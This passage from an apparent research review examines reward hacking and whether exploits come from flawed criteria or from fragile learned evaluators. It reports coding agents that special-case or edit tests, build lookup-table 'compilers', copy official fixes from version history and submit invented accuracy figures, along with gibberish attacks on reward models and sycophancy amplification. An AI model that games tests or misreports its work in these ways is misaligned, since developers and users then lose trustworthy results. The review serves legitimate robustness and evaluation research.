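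Shah gave an example without a persuader. An AI that values diamonds finds a way to save energy by allowing more impurities. Its factories are so large that even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile, so it must decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency then puts pressure on its concept of a diamond, much as an actor puts pressure on a grader. Another participant replied that an agent committed to diamonds would notice the threat and protect the concept, perhaps by fixing a purity threshold before making the change. Shah thought a grader-optimiser that could reflect on its grader might take similar precautions.

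### Whether any planner can avoid evaluating plans

Several commenters doubted that the alternative was really different. One thought that human brains choose plans more or less by optimising the output of a grader, and that no AI with general human-level ability could avoid doing the same. Dai added that an AI that didn't maximise might lose out to a competitor that did.

Turner replied to Dai that searching every plan is wasteful, because the agent must also spend effort defending its evaluations against its own search. He later clarified that value-child may use a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser. That person would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

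The distinction is harder to see in the short program Turner wrote to sketch value-child's planning. The program starts with an empty plan. A generative model suggests five changes, and the program accepts the first that raises the plan's evaluation by the part of the agent that values diamonds. It repeats this until the model can't suggest an improvement. Shah asked why this didn't count as optimising the output of a grader, since every accepted change raises the evaluation.

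One answer is that the generative model limits the search. It generates sensible changes, so the program rarely comes across a plan that scores well because of an error in the evaluation. A KL penalty similarly keeps a language model close to its ordinary outputs. A commenter gave the example of a 600-word-piece essay in praise of a company. Sampling from GPT-3, an early large language model, would usually give a reasonable essay, but he expected a search for the highest-scoring text to return something like "good" repeated 600 times. If so, though, the safety comes from how the agent generates plans and how long it searches. Shah had made the same point about considering only two or three plans. He thought this was no safer in itself, because someone still has to explain where those plans came from.

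Turner and Shah eventually seemed to agree that the program was not a grader-optimiser, but Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the term's exact definition and relied on examples. They still disagreed about the total effort each approach would take. Turner thought it would be far harder to get good results from a grader-optimiser than from an agent with its own values, while Shah thought it unclear which was more promising.

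They disagreed less about practice. Shah wanted to keep working on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, because better judgements would help to train the right values. Turner agreed that such methods would produce agents with direct goals, and said he didn't expect developers to end up with grader-optimisers. If he is right, developers don't need a grader that withstands every plan a finished agent might devise, but they still need one accurate enough to train that agent.

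## Do exploits meet the criterion or only fool the network?

To repair an evaluator, developers need to know which gap its exploits came from, and in some cases this is easy to tell. If a reward model gives nonsense a high score, the exploit comes from the learning gap, because no sensible standard would reward nonsense. Exploits of software tests come from the specification gap.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

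In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The attacking model writes a reply to a prompt, then a fixed substitution swaps each token (a word or piece of a word) for another, which turns the reply into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The attack uses only the scores and has no KL penalty.

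The researchers tried two substitutions. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other decodes one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. They tested both on 100 prompts with eight replies each, then repeated the experiment on a second reward model.

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
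| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Attack with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 replies outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts on the Llama-based model, and 743 did on the Qwen-based one. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated many times among scraps of several languages. This scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If we convert these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted odds that an annotator would prefer the gibberish are about 500,000 to 1.

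The random tokens, used as a control, scored badly, so the reward model doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search was essential. The shuffled replies from which the attack started are perhaps a better control. Every "the" in them turns into the same wrong token, so they keep the repetitions of ordinary writing, which random tokens mostly lack. Before training, the shuffled replies averaged −18.15, and only about 1% beat the reference answer.

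This rules out a crude version of non-robustness, in which a network gives arbitrary scores to any unfamiliar input, as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier did with random noise. The need for a search fits Gilmer and colleagues' account of rare errors in high dimensions very well, but it also fits the broad reading of edge instantiation, on which any learned function should have its maximum somewhere strange. The control therefore doesn't favour either explanation. The evidence against the narrow reading is the gibberish itself, because it meets no standard that anyone would write for an answer.

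The high scores also seem fragile. When the researchers cut the replies from the second attack short, the replies averaged less than GPT-5's answers at every shortened length. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048, so most of the score depended on the last eighth of the reply. If the reward model were simply rewarding some feature of the text, the score should have risen gradually as more of that feature appeared.

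Ordinary training is unlikely to find these strings, since it has no substitution step and usually has a KL penalty. The experiment shows that very large errors exist and can be found using scores alone, but it doesn't measure how often developers run into them by accident.

### Scorers of reasoning steps

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which is closer to ordinary training, tested process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that estimate how likely a solution is to succeed. Another, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, is meant to find the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. All scores run from 0 to 1.

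At the lowest level of pressure, they edited solutions without any search. Rewording a solution or making it wordier rarely changed its score by more than 0.1. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the unchanged solution no longer answered it, lowered the score by 0.85 on average with Qwen but by only 0.45 with the larger Skywork model. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the score by 0.78 with Qwen and 0.15 with Skywork.

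Next, they used gradients to find a string of 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The string was mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight unseen ones. On the same unseen solutions, the larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. With so few solutions, the last two changes may be noise, but neither model's average rose nearly as much as the small one's.

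At the highest level, a small language model was trained by reinforcement learning with a process reward model's score as its only reward. With the small Skywork model as evaluator, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. AIME problems are very hard for a language model of this size, so the low accuracy alone isn't surprising, but the reward should not have risen so far without more correct answers.

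To find out what the evaluator was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had come from style. This part belongs to the learning gap, because the chance that a solution succeeds doesn't depend on its wording. The other 57% survived the rewording, but it isn't necessarily sound reasoning, because it didn't bring correct answers either.

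Training against the Qwen model ended differently. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model had learned to reply to every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A careful person looking for the first error in that reply would find none and would have to give it full marks, as would a scorer that detected errors perfectly. The reply meets the criterion, so this exploit belongs to the specification gap. Qwen had withstood the adversarial strings, but this exploit still worked because the criterion never required a solution to make progress towards an answer.

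### Hand-written rewards

The case for the specification gap is clearest when the evaluator has no learned part. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described a collection of about 60 cases in which a system satisfied the letter of its objective without doing what its designers intended. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race. It circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race.

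In both cases, the reward was a few lines of code that ran exactly as written, and adversarial training could not have improved it. Krakovna and colleagues blame a mis-specified task and find no flaw in the learning algorithm. They say the same of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designers had assumed, probably without noticing, that the simulator's physics wouldn't allow this.

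These cases support edge instantiation to different degrees. The boat fits it well, because circling earned more than racing and a stronger search would still have favoured circling. The Lego arm is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's hypothesis, because flipping the block may only have tied with stacking. If the two blocks were the same size, stacking would have raised the bottom face by exactly as much, so it could also have earned the highest score, and flipping was just an easier way to get it.

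### Coding agents that pass tests

A suite of software tests also has a maximum score that an honest solution can reach. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination and required nothing beyond the written specification.

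One task was to write a C compiler. An agent wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept it because it had the higher visible score.

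Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap between visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking. Much of that gap looks more like unfinished work that the visible tests couldn't detect, so their figures are a poor measure of how common exploits are.

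*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. For example, a test for a function that checks for prime numbers might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told the agent to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass had to be an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects, 54% of another, and 2.9% of a set of short puzzles.

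Some agents special-cased the tests, for example by adding a line that returns "not prime" when the input is 7. Others edited the tests, made a function's answer depend on how many times it had been called, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. On another set of short puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loosely worded instructions and 1% under the strictest wording. The tests and the specification gap were the same in both conditions, so the gap made exploits possible but did not alone determine whether the agent used them.

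Exploits were also more common where the tests unintentionally failed to match the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers to the tests in at most 2.1% of 145 clear problems. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions, the rates were 22% to 44%, which is only two to four problems.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one, the agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never opened the trained model. It then submitted invented figures with an empty file, and the script ran every check it contained.

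### Rates across model generations

Exploit rates have moved sharply from one generation of models to the next, in both directions. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined the records of 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a passed task as a violation if at least one passing attempt showed deliberate exploitation. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, they found:

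| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of these agents had searched the project's version history, found the official fix that human programmers made later, and copied it. The copied code may be perfectly good, but the benchmark's designers wanted evidence that the model could write it, and passing the test with copied code doesn't provide that.

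The fall in the latest models may not reflect better behaviour. Access to the version history and the internet differed between runs, and Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the fall to alignment. They could rule out that the rate fell because Fable 5.1 passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 did pass. Their verdicts come from language models, which are themselves learned evaluators. In a sample of attempts, these judges agreed with two human readers on all 31 attempts where the readers agreed with each other.

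Other measurements show no consistent trend. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating in more capable models overall, but less in newer Claude models than in an older one. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured was larger for weaker models, and *EvilGenie* found no significant change over time. Training seems to matter more than size in at least one family. Thaman recorded exploits in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% of runs by R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and had much more reinforcement learning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's exploit rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

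The rates matter less to the dispute between the two readings than the fact that the exploits exist. These tests all did what their code specified, so a fragile neural evaluator can't have caused the exploits.

### Long and flattering answers

Reward models often favour long answers and flattery. This may be because the network mislearned the annotators' standard, or because the standard itself favours them.

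There is evidence that people really do prefer longer responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt, so differences between questions or raters couldn't explain the result. Features such as length and formatting were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of qualities such as factuality, which the same people had been asked about in a survey. But half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, and at that length a longer answer often contains more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise attributes part of the link between length and reward to real information, and cites a finding that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

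*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated length from content by using a language model to make answers wordier without changing what they said. It made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, then compared which versions people and reward models preferred. Averaged over the five features, people's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's correlated clearly positively (+0.36). Reward models scored the wordier version higher about 60% of the time. People therefore reward length that adds information, while reward models also reward some length that adds none, so the preference for padding is mainly a learning gap.

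With lists, by contrast, people's preferences were close to those of the reward models, which preferred lists in about 90% of pairs. If assistants overuse bullet points, their trainers' taste is probably the cause, and a more accurate reward model wouldn't help.

Flattery is the hardest of these exploits to classify. People and reward models each chose flattering answers over plain ones roughly half the time, while language models acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models mirror human tendencies here, but the similar averages hide disagreement over individual pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on about 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

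*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three real training datasets of human preferences and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Even a slight bias in raters' choices can make a model sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how optimisation magnifies such a bias. Suppose annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when all else is equal. An accurate reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.2 higher, since the natural logarithm of 55/45 is about 0.2. Under a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. If the original model agreed with the user in half of its answers, the optimised one would agree in 98%. The reward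 model makes no error in this example. The annotators' standard slightly favours agreement, which the designers didn't intend, and optimisation amplifies that preference.

### A diagnostic for new exploits

Developers who find a new exploit can run four checks on it. None is conclusive alone.

| Check | Suggests a learning gap | Suggests a specification gap | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
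| Rescore the output with an evaluator trained separately on the same standard | The new score is low | The new score is high | The evaluators may share an error, or the new one may be wrong |
| Paraphrase the output and keep its meaning | The score falls | The score holds | The rewrite may alter the content, or the standard may cover style |
| Ask careful raters to apply only the written standard | They mark it down | They mark it up | They may follow their own idea of what is wanted, or be fooled too |
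| Retrain on new labels under the same standard, then search again | The exploit goes away | The same kind returns | Too few labels can leave an error in place, and a weak search can miss one |

Careful raters can settle the question quickly for the gibberish, since nobody needs special training to see that a list of programming terms isn't a story. Rescoring outputs with a second reward model is less reliable. In the study of heavy-tailed rewards described earlier, the second model's score for the attacking model's outputs rose at first and then fell. The fall is evidence of the learning gap, but a developer who had stopped early would have seen both reward models give higher scores. Adversarial images often transfer between networks, so high scores from two models wouldn't show that gibberish met the standard.

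Gibberish can't be paraphrased, because it has no meaning to preserve. Cutting it short is a rough substitute, and the score collapsed when the last eighth was missing, which suggests a quirk of the network. Zhang and colleagues propose retraining on the gibberish, and Bukharin and colleagues have already used this sort of adversarial training with readable text. Low scores for the old strings after retraining would show little, because the network could have memorised them. A fresh attack with a different substitution would be informative.

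Rescoring could easily mislead when the exploit is excess length. Similar training comparisons would contain the same link between length and quality, so a second reward model trained on them would probably overrate the padding too. Disagreement between evaluators can also mislead. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good and manipulated answers. On average, each preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but they failed on different manipulations. In a category called "hedge stripping", one model chose the good answer in only 21% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. If a model like that disagreed with another evaluator about such an answer, it would probably be wrong.

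Paraphrasing is more useful for testing length, provided the rewrite shortens the answer and keeps every fact. Bharadwaj and colleagues did the reverse, using controlled pairs in which one answer was made longer without adding facts, and their results suggest the learning gap. Evidence from careful raters also suggests it, but Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length, although people who had asked for shorter answers did give it less. A rater may sincerely apply a standard that doesn't mention length and still reward longer answers.

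Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with added examples in which a padded, vague or otherwise doctored answer lost to a better one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points on vagueness and 17 on jargon, but by only 3 on length. The preference for length may come from the raters, or the new examples may have been too few or too mild. The test used fixed pairs of answers, so a new search might still have found something else to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation to another. That would happen if the standard were flawed, but also if the network had several separate errors.

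For special-cased tests, the result of rescoring depends on what counts as the same standard. The lookup-table compiler will score 97% again if another computer runs the same tests, so the exploit meets the criterion. It scored 0% on the hidden tests, but those measure something closer to the intended value, and treating them as a second evaluator of the same criterion would lead to a wrong diagnosis of a learning gap. A solution may also fail hidden tests because of an ordinary bug, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't count every solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones as hacking.

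The compiler recognised each test program by a numerical fingerprint of its text and looked up the answer in a table. Rewriting the compiler's code in a different style wouldn't change its score, because the table would still hold the same answers. Paraphrasing the tests is more revealing, because adding a blank line to a test program should defeat the lookup but make no difference to a real compiler. Raters need careful instructions, because anyone who reads the code will want to fail it, but a rater who applies only the rule "these tests pass" has to pass it.

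A test suite can't be retrained, so developers add tests or close loopholes and let the agents try again. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Luo and colleagues blocked access to the version history in one repair task and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, however, an agent found another copy of the protected material elsewhere in the system. After they removed that copy, two models made four new attempts each. One of the eight attempts passed honestly, and none reached the protected material.

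## Does a more robust evaluator remove the exploits?

If exploits come from errors in the network, developers should be able to remove the exploits by finding those errors and training on them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried this with reward models for chat assistants. After two rounds of training, the attack they used to find errors stopped working. A language model trained with the resulting reward model also stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps as usual.

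### Finding errors through disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model instead of paying people to judge thousands of strange new responses. If the model under attack scores a response highly and the second model scores it very low, at least one of them is wrong, and the researchers assumed it was the one under attack.

They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write such responses. Let R1 be the score from the reward model under attack and R2 the score from the second one, both rescaled so that scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If R1 is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacking model earns

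R1 − λ × R2

and otherwise it earns much less. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response with an R1 of 1 and an R2 of −3 earns 31, while one that both models score at 3 earns −27. The attacker therefore looks mainly for text that the second model scores very low, and needs only an above-average score from the first.

To check whether disagreement indicates poor quality, they copied the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model supplies the "gold" scores. Disagreement between two smaller reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacking model's responses. Disagreement is therefore informative mostly when it is large, which counts against marking down every response whose score is slightly uncertain.

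The attack worked on three leading reward models. In the table, an attack succeeds if the reward model scores the attacking response above an ordinary one but human judges prefer the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Success of the attack | Success of ordinary heavy optimisation | A typical exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
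| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Leaving out all punctuation |

These exploits come from the learning gap. They differed between models and mostly failed to transfer, as the non-robustness account predicts for evaluators trained differently. But the attack rewards responses that a second model scores low, which selects for exploits that don't transfer to that model, so these results are weaker evidence for the account than they seem.

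To make a reward model more robust, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with a good ordinary response and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. Using many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another and the network overfitted to them. Accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed (83.3% before and 84.0% after), but the process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

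In the experiment with gold scores, the hardened reward models only slightly raised the highest gold score that a policy reached, but they largely removed the later decline. A developer who already knew exactly when to stop training would have gained little. In practice, developers don't have a gold score for deciding when to stop, so a longer safe period is useful.

### Errors that both reward models share

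Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if every reward model overrates it. Training even discourages the attacker from producing such responses. For example, two reward models trained on labels from the annotators who weren't told to penalise made-up claims would both give a high score to the summary with the invented happy ending, so the attacker would lose reward by writing it. The method removes errors peculiar to one network but leaves the specification gap unchanged.

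In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on sycophancy, excess length and gaming of software tests, three exploits that similar reward models are likely to share. They measured sycophancy by whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against various versions of a reward model.

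| Exploit | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Hardened through disagreement | Hardened on Beigi's attacks | With an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Test gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Hardening through disagreement prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy, 72% of the rise in length and 39% of the rise in test gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining increases to biases in the training data that both reward models learned. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and they were comparing a rival's method with their own.

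Their own method adds an auditor, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The auditor learns from a second language model, which is trained to get high rewards while avoiding detection. During the final training, the method multiplies each reward by the auditor's probability raised to a power of 2 or 3, so a response with a low probability gets very little reward.

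The auditor could distinguish responses that the reward model could not. Among high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the auditor gave genuine ones 0.89 and exploits 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about quality that its final score did not reflect. This favours the view that better training can remove such errors. But the researchers had checked the auditor's examples of genuine responses against separate measures of success on each task, which gave the auditor information that the original comparisons may have lacked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better criterion. The researchers also warn that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

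An auditor trained on sycophancy recognised padded answers fairly well, and vice versa. Given one genuine response and one exploit, the auditors rated the genuine one higher about three-quarters of the time. When either the training or the test involved software, the figure fell to 55–62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

### Training against one attack and facing another

Protection against attacks on reward models is similarly uneven. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) hardened a 3-billion-parameter reward model in several ways and tested each version against several attacks. They started with 100 prompts for which every version ranked a good response above three bad ones.

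Three of the attacks edit a bad response step by step until it outscores the good one. The first inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words. The second uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The third uses another language model to generate replacements that fit the context. Each of these three attacks makes up to 512 edits and tests 256 candidates at every step. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the good response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

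| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On small changes to token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| On unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
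| On all four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on token vectors, the numbers that represent each token inside the network, adapts the method of Mądry and colleagues to text. It gave the least protection against edits. Training on character edits helped much more against character edits than against gradient-guided swaps. Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the inserted-sentence attack. The combined training did best or tied for best against three of the four attacks.

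Hardening an evaluator against one attack can make another easier. Tamber and colleagues also tested rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Training a reranker on unrelated sentences cut the success rate of attacks that use such sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%.

Plausible word swaps worked against every version of the reward model. Even after the combined training, they succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model, since a plausible new word can turn a wrong answer into a right one. But that can't explain why scrambled characters still worked in 62.7% of cases.

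The hardened reward models still produced better policies. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against an ordinary reward model and against two that had received the combined training. A language-model judge preferred the answers from policies trained against the hardened models in about 46% of comparisons and those from the policy trained against the ordinary model in 39% to 43%. The rest were ties. The policies trained against the hardened models also drifted less from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The gain is small, and this comparison would miss any exploit that also works on the judge.

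The more strongly hardened reward model predicted ordinary human comparisons less accurately than the standard one, yet policies trained against it did better. This supports the earlier argument from the spheres experiment that an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it behaves when a search is run against it.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) found some evidence of wider protection in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They trained a language model on reversed preferences so that it would write bad responses. At each step they took its most likely next tokens and chose among them partly by the reward model's score. This produced readable bad responses with high scores. They generated good responses with low scores in the opposite way, then retrained the reward model on both kinds with corrected labels. On average, the retrained model coped better with padding,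 capital letters, repetition and misspellings, although they hadn't designed the training examples around those changes. But the corrected labels still follow the original preferences, so this method can't supply a requirement that the annotators were never given.

### Delaying an exploit and eliminating it

Hardening an evaluator can eliminate an exploit, so that no search can find it, or only delay it, so that a search needs more effort to find it. Most of these results show delays. Against hardened evaluators, policies trained for two to three times as many steps before they became worse than their starting point, and word-swap exploits needed 83 edits instead of 49.

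Overcoming a delay can take little extra optimisation, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a policy writes a certain exploit once in 10,000 responses. Best-of-1,000 sampling then has a 9.5% chance of including it. If hardening the reward model and retraining the policy makes the exploit ten times rarer, the chance falls to 1%, but it returns to 9.5% if the developers draw 10,000 samples. By the formula for best-of-n, this increase in samples adds only 2.3 nats of KL.

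Bukharin and colleagues' attack failed after two rounds, which shows only that one kind of search no longer succeeds, not that the exploits have been eliminated. The attack started from an ordinary language model and depended on a particular second reward model to spot errors. An attacker using the token substitutions that produced Zhang and colleagues' gibberish would search a very different set of strings. Tamber and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that protection against one of these attacks would carry over fully to the other.

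Developers don't always need to eliminate exploits. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argued that an optimiser may do the task properly once cheating becomes harder than honest work. Delaying the exploits is then enough, provided that honest work earns a high score and cheating doesn't become easy again later in training. To find out whether they have eliminated the exploits or only delayed them, developers would have to keep optimising well past the point where the old reward model failed, and attack the new one with methods they hadn't used to train it.

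### What robust image classifiers still accept

Researchers have worked on robustness for much longer in vision than in reward modelling. One of the best recent CIFAR-10 classifiers is about 71% accurate on attacked photographs, up from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) asked what other inputs such networks accept.

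They considered all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they began with random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the network's confidence until it passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the maximum is 3,072.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along separate perpendicular directions. Then

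participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. If their variance is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along the first.

The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In a space of d dimensions, the second distance exceeds the first by more than 10% with probability 1.1^(−d). That probability is 39% in 10 dimensions but less than 0.01% in 100, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. With too few samples, the measure underestimates the dimension, so its results for the networks are lower bounds.

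| Images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |

Almost all the images the standard network accepted looked like noise to people. The same happened with larger images and with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures to captions. The images CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" occupied more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did those it matched to a meaningless string of letters.

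Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. In a simplified model, the accepted images form a d-dimensional ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of all images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is at least about (3,072 − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. The first term is about 510 for d = 10 and 2 for d = 3,060. If the images accepted as "cat" extend in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted sets of images with fewer dimensions, and those sets lay further from random images.

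Every search began with noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a small step is enough to turn noise into a confident "cat", the samples will vary in almost as many directions as the noise, so the participation ratio partly measures how little the search had to change. The ratio also doesn't measure volume, since points on the surface of a ball vary equally in every direction although the surface has no volume. The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do therefore rests on an extra assumption about the shape of the set of accepted images.

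The comparison with people is also indirect. Salvatore and colleagues measured natural photographs, not every image that people would call a cat. That larger set also extends in all 3,072 directions, though only a short way in most, because people would still recognise a cat with faint noise added to each pixel. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly. The search failed for two combinations of network and class, and the researchers left out networks with masked gradients.

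Even with these caveats, the trend favours the view that the non-robustness is removable, though the remaining mismatch counts against calling the problem solved. For a few classes with unusually few dimensions, such as horse, dog and deer, searches on the most robust networks began to produce recognisable animals. Nobody had trained these networks to shrink the set of images they accept, so the remaining noise images are weak evidence about what training directly against them could achieve.

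### Exploits that also change what people see

As networks become more robust, the images that fool them begin to affect people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs to change how ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified them. They showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

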